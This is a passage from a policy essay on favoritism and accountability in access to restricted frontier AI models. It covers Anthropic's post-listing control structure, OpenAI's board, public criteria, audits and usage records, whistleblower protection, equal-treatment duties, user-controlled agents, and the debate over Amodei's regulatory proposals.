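80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models they haven't released. Access to the best models could narrow if they become more dangerous or competition weakens.

An AI company has good reasons to prevent an employee from using an unreleased model to pick stocks or help a cousin's startup, because it doesn't want staff stealing its computing power or leaking its model. It has much less reason to stop its executives from using the model against a customer or a regulator. 80,000 Hours suggests stronger internal security and alignment audits, which test whether a model has hidden aims. Those would help against theft and secret loyalties, but an audit could find nothing wrong with the model even if executives were openly telling it to plan a lobbying campaign.

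AI companies may also favor certain customers. Amazon and Google were among the first to get Mythos, and both own shares in Anthropic. Their shares generally carry no votes, so they can't elect directors who would favor them, but a company may still want to please its large investors. Amazon and Google also run widely used software, so a fair test for favoritism would compare them with companies that run equally important software but own no shares in Anthropic.

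### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the October filing for the sale, which splits control between a trust and the company's founders. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the division of board seats, and *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news story, describes a role for employees.

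| Who | What they control | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (five trustees) | Four of the seven board seats | A board committee can reject its choice for one of the four and let employees decide |
| Seven co-founders, through one shared share | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the other three board seats | If most of them can't agree, the share's votes split the way the public's do |
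| Public shareholders | The other 49.9% | They can't change a result while most of the founders agree |
| Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | The shares gain votes if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them |

The founders' share carries no right to profits, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Four of the seven founders can direct its votes today, but if only three remained, two could.

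Founders of technology companies often keep control in a similar way. At SpaceX, Elon Musk is entitled to about 42 percent of the company's cash flow but holds more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). Control of Anthropic is less concentrated because neither the trust nor the founders can choose the whole board.

This looks a little like the Sierra Leonean chiefdoms that did better with several ruling families. But those families competed for support, while the trust and the founders may agree. The founders helped select the first trustees, and sitting trustees fill vacancies. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust's governing agreement wasn't public before the listing. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

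Freedom from investors could help the board delay a profitable but dangerous release. It helps an organization that wants access much less, because neither the trustees nor the founders are accountable to customers. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over daily management. Stokel-Walker adds that the filing doesn't make clear who makes the final decision about releasing a dangerous model.

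OpenAI has clearer rules on this point. Its chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a safety committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can halt the release. The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, although many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

The power to remove a leader can be weak in practice. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after an employee revolt and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the board had acted over a breakdown in trust, not AI safety, and the case had nothing to do with theft. But as in the Sahel village association that re-elected its leader against the donor's wishes, people who depended on the leader's success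 sided with him against those who were supposed to oversee him.

### Published criteria and a public list

Published criteria let an organization see whether it qualifies, and they make it easier to recognize a favor to an unqualified friend. Zambia's school grants are an encouraging precedent, because they were much safer when a rule determined them.

De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government can publish criteria without revealing secrets. For decades, export-control rules have given public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by describing in general terms which hacking abilities bring a model under review and which organizations may use it early.

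A gatekeeper could evade this rule by writing criteria that sound neutral but favor its friends. For example, requiring 50 full-time security engineers would suit a large bank but exclude rural hospitals. Criteria can also unintentionally fail to reflect need, as West Bengal's formula for village grants did, so someone should compare the organizations that qualify with those that most need protection.

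A public list of recipients lets reporters and rejected applicants make that comparison. After Uganda published its school grants, more of the money reached the schools, though much else had changed too. In Indonesia, the rice cards helped only the households that received them, which suggests that a list works better if each organization also learns that it is entitled to access.

The list could still be misleading. A company might name every partner but not reveal that some got the model three months earlier or with far more computing power. It could also help a friend by letting a listed partner run the model on the friend's behalf. The list would therefore need to show when each partner got access and how much computing power it received, and partners would have to report whom they run the model for.

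### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

Time limits reduce the value of a favor, because early access is worth less if everyone else gets the model in a month. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government names a legal power to stop it and states its reasons.

None of the development studies tested a deadline like this, and Platteau and Gaspart's model suggests a drawback. A partner whose exclusive access is about to end has little to fear from a threat to withdraw it, just like a village leader who has received the last installment of aid. A deadline could also pass before defenders have fixed the flaws an AI model can find.

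Gatekeepers could get around deadlines on exclusive access by giving the same partners every new model first, so that each exclusive period is short but the partners' advantage never ends. Deadlines would work better if gatekeepers had to reopen the list of early partners for each model, perhaps filling some places by lottery.

Applicants who are refused also need to be told why and have somewhere to appeal. The bargaining model behind the rice cards implies that gatekeepers would treat applicants better if complaining were easier. De Mooy wants developers to receive a written explanation of any decision against them, redacted only for narrow security reasons, and to be able to appeal to another government authority. These protections would also help organizations that want to become partners.

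In Uganda, poor communities got less of their school grants when protesting took time and money, which suggests that relying on appeals is risky. A small utility would face the same problem against the NSA, and might also worry about angering the officials who will decide its next application. A gatekeeper could also answer every appeal by citing "national security", or take six months to decide about a lead that lasts only four months. Appeals would be more useful with a short standard form, a two-week limit and a reviewer who can see the classified evidence.

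### Random audits and records of internal use

Audits reduced corruption in Brazil and theft in Indonesia, but officials in the audited villages on Java gave more jobs to their relatives. Auditors who check only whether a company completed its forms could miss similar favoritism in who gets access to AI. To catch it, they would have to ask why one applicant got access and a similar one didn't.

Brazil's method needs some changes because it was used to select from thousands of towns, while only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Auditors could inspect every company and use a lottery to choose which decisions and dates to examine. Someone other than the administration in power would have to run the lottery, or officials could use audits to harass companies that had criticized them.

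Suppose a company makes 200 decisions a year about restricted access and 20 of them are favors. If auditors pick 20 decisions at random, they have about an 89 percent chance of picking at least one favor. But if the files contain so little detail that auditors recognize only one favor in four, their chance of catching at least one falls to about 40 percent. Better files would help them more than checking a few extra decisions.

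Records of internal use would provide such files for unreleased models. They should show who used a model, when, for what purpose and with how much computing power. A company could require staff to record a purpose before starting a large task, just as Bihar's officials had to name each worker before any money was transferred.

Employees could mislabel a lobbying project as "safety testing", or executives could run a copy of the model outside the recorded system. Auditors could check for unrecorded use by comparing the records with the total use of the company's chips, much as Olken's engineers compared the gravel in a road with the gravel on the invoice. Small tasks would still be hard to detect. Auditors may also grow friendly with companies they visit every year, so they should rotate and shouldn't depend on the company for their pay or next job.

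### Protecting staff who report abuse

Employees can see things that an auditor might not, such as an executive telling them to move a friend's company up the queue. But a company hotline that reports to the executives it is supposed to monitor would have the same weakness as the comment forms that neighborhood heads handed out in Java. Employees' reports should go directly to an outside body.

Legal protection matters because people who report abuse can lose their livelihoods. The accountant who helped expose the Sahel leader lost his job. A company could punish an employee less openly, such as by including them in a later round of layoffs. Employees who own shares may also keep quiet because a scandal would make them poorer, just as villagers had little reason to report a theft if doing so would end the aid.

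Secret rules make reporting even harder, because an engineer who can't read a rule can hardly report that a company has broken it. One critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objects that most staff at AI companies lack security clearances, so they can't learn how the government's system works.

### A duty to treat customers equally

A non-discrimination duty would require a company to offer similar customers the same models, prices and speeds. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, which summarizes a study by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, argues that such duties will become necessary as AI comes to resemble an essential service like electricity. Otherwise a private monopoly could decide arbitrarily who gets access.

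The equal-treatment rule in rural Kenya reduced bias between wards, but councillors then sought more control over other decisions. An AI company might likewise charge everyone the same price while giving its friends faster answers or better technical help. It could also offer a discount for orders so large that only one customer can place them, or refuse to serve a competitor on safety grounds. A regulator would struggle to question that refusal without knowing what the model can do.

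Outsiders can test part of this duty of equal treatment. A startup and a large company could send identical tasks at the same moment and compare the answers and waiting times. Equal treatment is therefore easier to check than the fairness of a secret selection. The law would need to say whether the duty also covers an AI company's own products, because a startup that competes with its supplier probably has most to fear from the supplier favoring those products.

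### What attackers and rivals could learn

All this disclosure could do damage. A list of organizations with Mythos would also be a list of places to steal it from, and a precise description of the government's tests could help someone build a dangerous model that passes them. Records of internal use might show competitors what a company plans to build next. The danger remains even if only the government holds the information. The Congressional Research Service warns that a large store of sensitive model data would attract attackers.

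Auditors can see records that the public can't. Inspectors with clearances could read them in full on a company's own premises, without making another copy that could be stolen. In Brazil, Avis and colleagues attributed most of the effect of audits to mayors' fear of legal action, so an audit may work even if much of the report stays secret, as long as someone can act on it. OpenAI told the government which partners had joined the GPT-5.6 preview, so officials already know some of the names.

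The criteria, the number of applicants and the number accepted could safely be public from the start. Each applicant could be told privately the reasons for the decision on its application. The government could publish partners' names later, once the model is on general sale or defenders have had time to fix the flaws, and show the detailed records only to auditors. De Mooy also suggests a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general (an official who investigates an agency from within) if the reviewing agency fails to report. That duty matters most when the government is the gatekeeper, because it is unlikely to prosecute itself.

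### Agents that answer to users

Auditors will never check most people's everyday access. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar propose a different kind of help: "agent advocates", which are AI agents that users control and that protect their interests. By contrast, they expect agents run by the large platforms to increase surveillance, make it harder for people to leave a platform and entrench the dominant companies.

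An advocate could help Maria, the hypothetical restaurant owner, detect losses she can't see. Each month it could give her AI provider the same tasks and record how good and fast the answers were. If thousands of advocates shared their results, they could show that the provider had moved customers on cheap plans to a weaker model. An advocate could then write the complaint. Indonesian households gained twice as much from their rice cards when the whole village knew about them, which suggests that sharing the results would matter as much as collecting them.

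The provider might recognize the test tasks and answer those with its best model, so advocates would have to disguise them as ordinary work. Platforms could also block advocates altogether. Maria's advocate would monitor a company poorly if it ran on that company's model. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar therefore call for broad access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, along with open technical standards and rules against shutting out competitors. Even then, an advocate couldn't find out who had received a secret model, so audits of restricted access would still be needed alongside it.

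### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Some AI companies have themselves asked for stricter rules. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for the leading labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

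David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that an industry controls its regulator or uses regulation to keep competitors out. Korinek and Vipra warned that AI monopolies could become powerful enough to capture regulation in this way.

The suspicion is reasonable, because fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If the required tests cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% for one with $100 million. Amodei's plan is for frontier labs, so most small companies might never have to pay. But a challenger would face the costs just as it was catching up to those labs.

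Other parts of the plan would restrain Anthropic too. Evaluators inside the labs could see how executives use unreleased models, which outsiders currently can't. The waiting period would limit a company's use of its own best model when the head start is most valuable. A company that wanted rules only to burden its rivals would have little reason to propose either measure, unless it expected to choose the evaluators or write the exceptions.

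The charge of capture applies at least as well to the existing voluntary framework. The order directed agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentioned no other group. Just Security argues that leading companies may gain more from influencing officials' discretion than from a comprehensive law. Companies can also lobby Congress, but Congress would have to publish its bill.

Sacks has also had unusual influence over the rules. The Brennan Center cites reports that, after stepping down as White House AI czar in March, he persuaded Trump to delay the executive order and dropped his opposition once the review period fell from 90 days to 30. His criticism of Amodei may still be right, but both men have helped shape rules for an industry in which they have a stake or close ties.

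The power to block training is the riskiest part of Amodei's plan, because it would give more discretion to a government that explained little when it shut down Anthropic's models. A government may need that power in an emergency. The law could limit the power by setting public thresholds, making each order expire after a few weeks, and letting the company challenge the order before a judge who can read the classified evidence.
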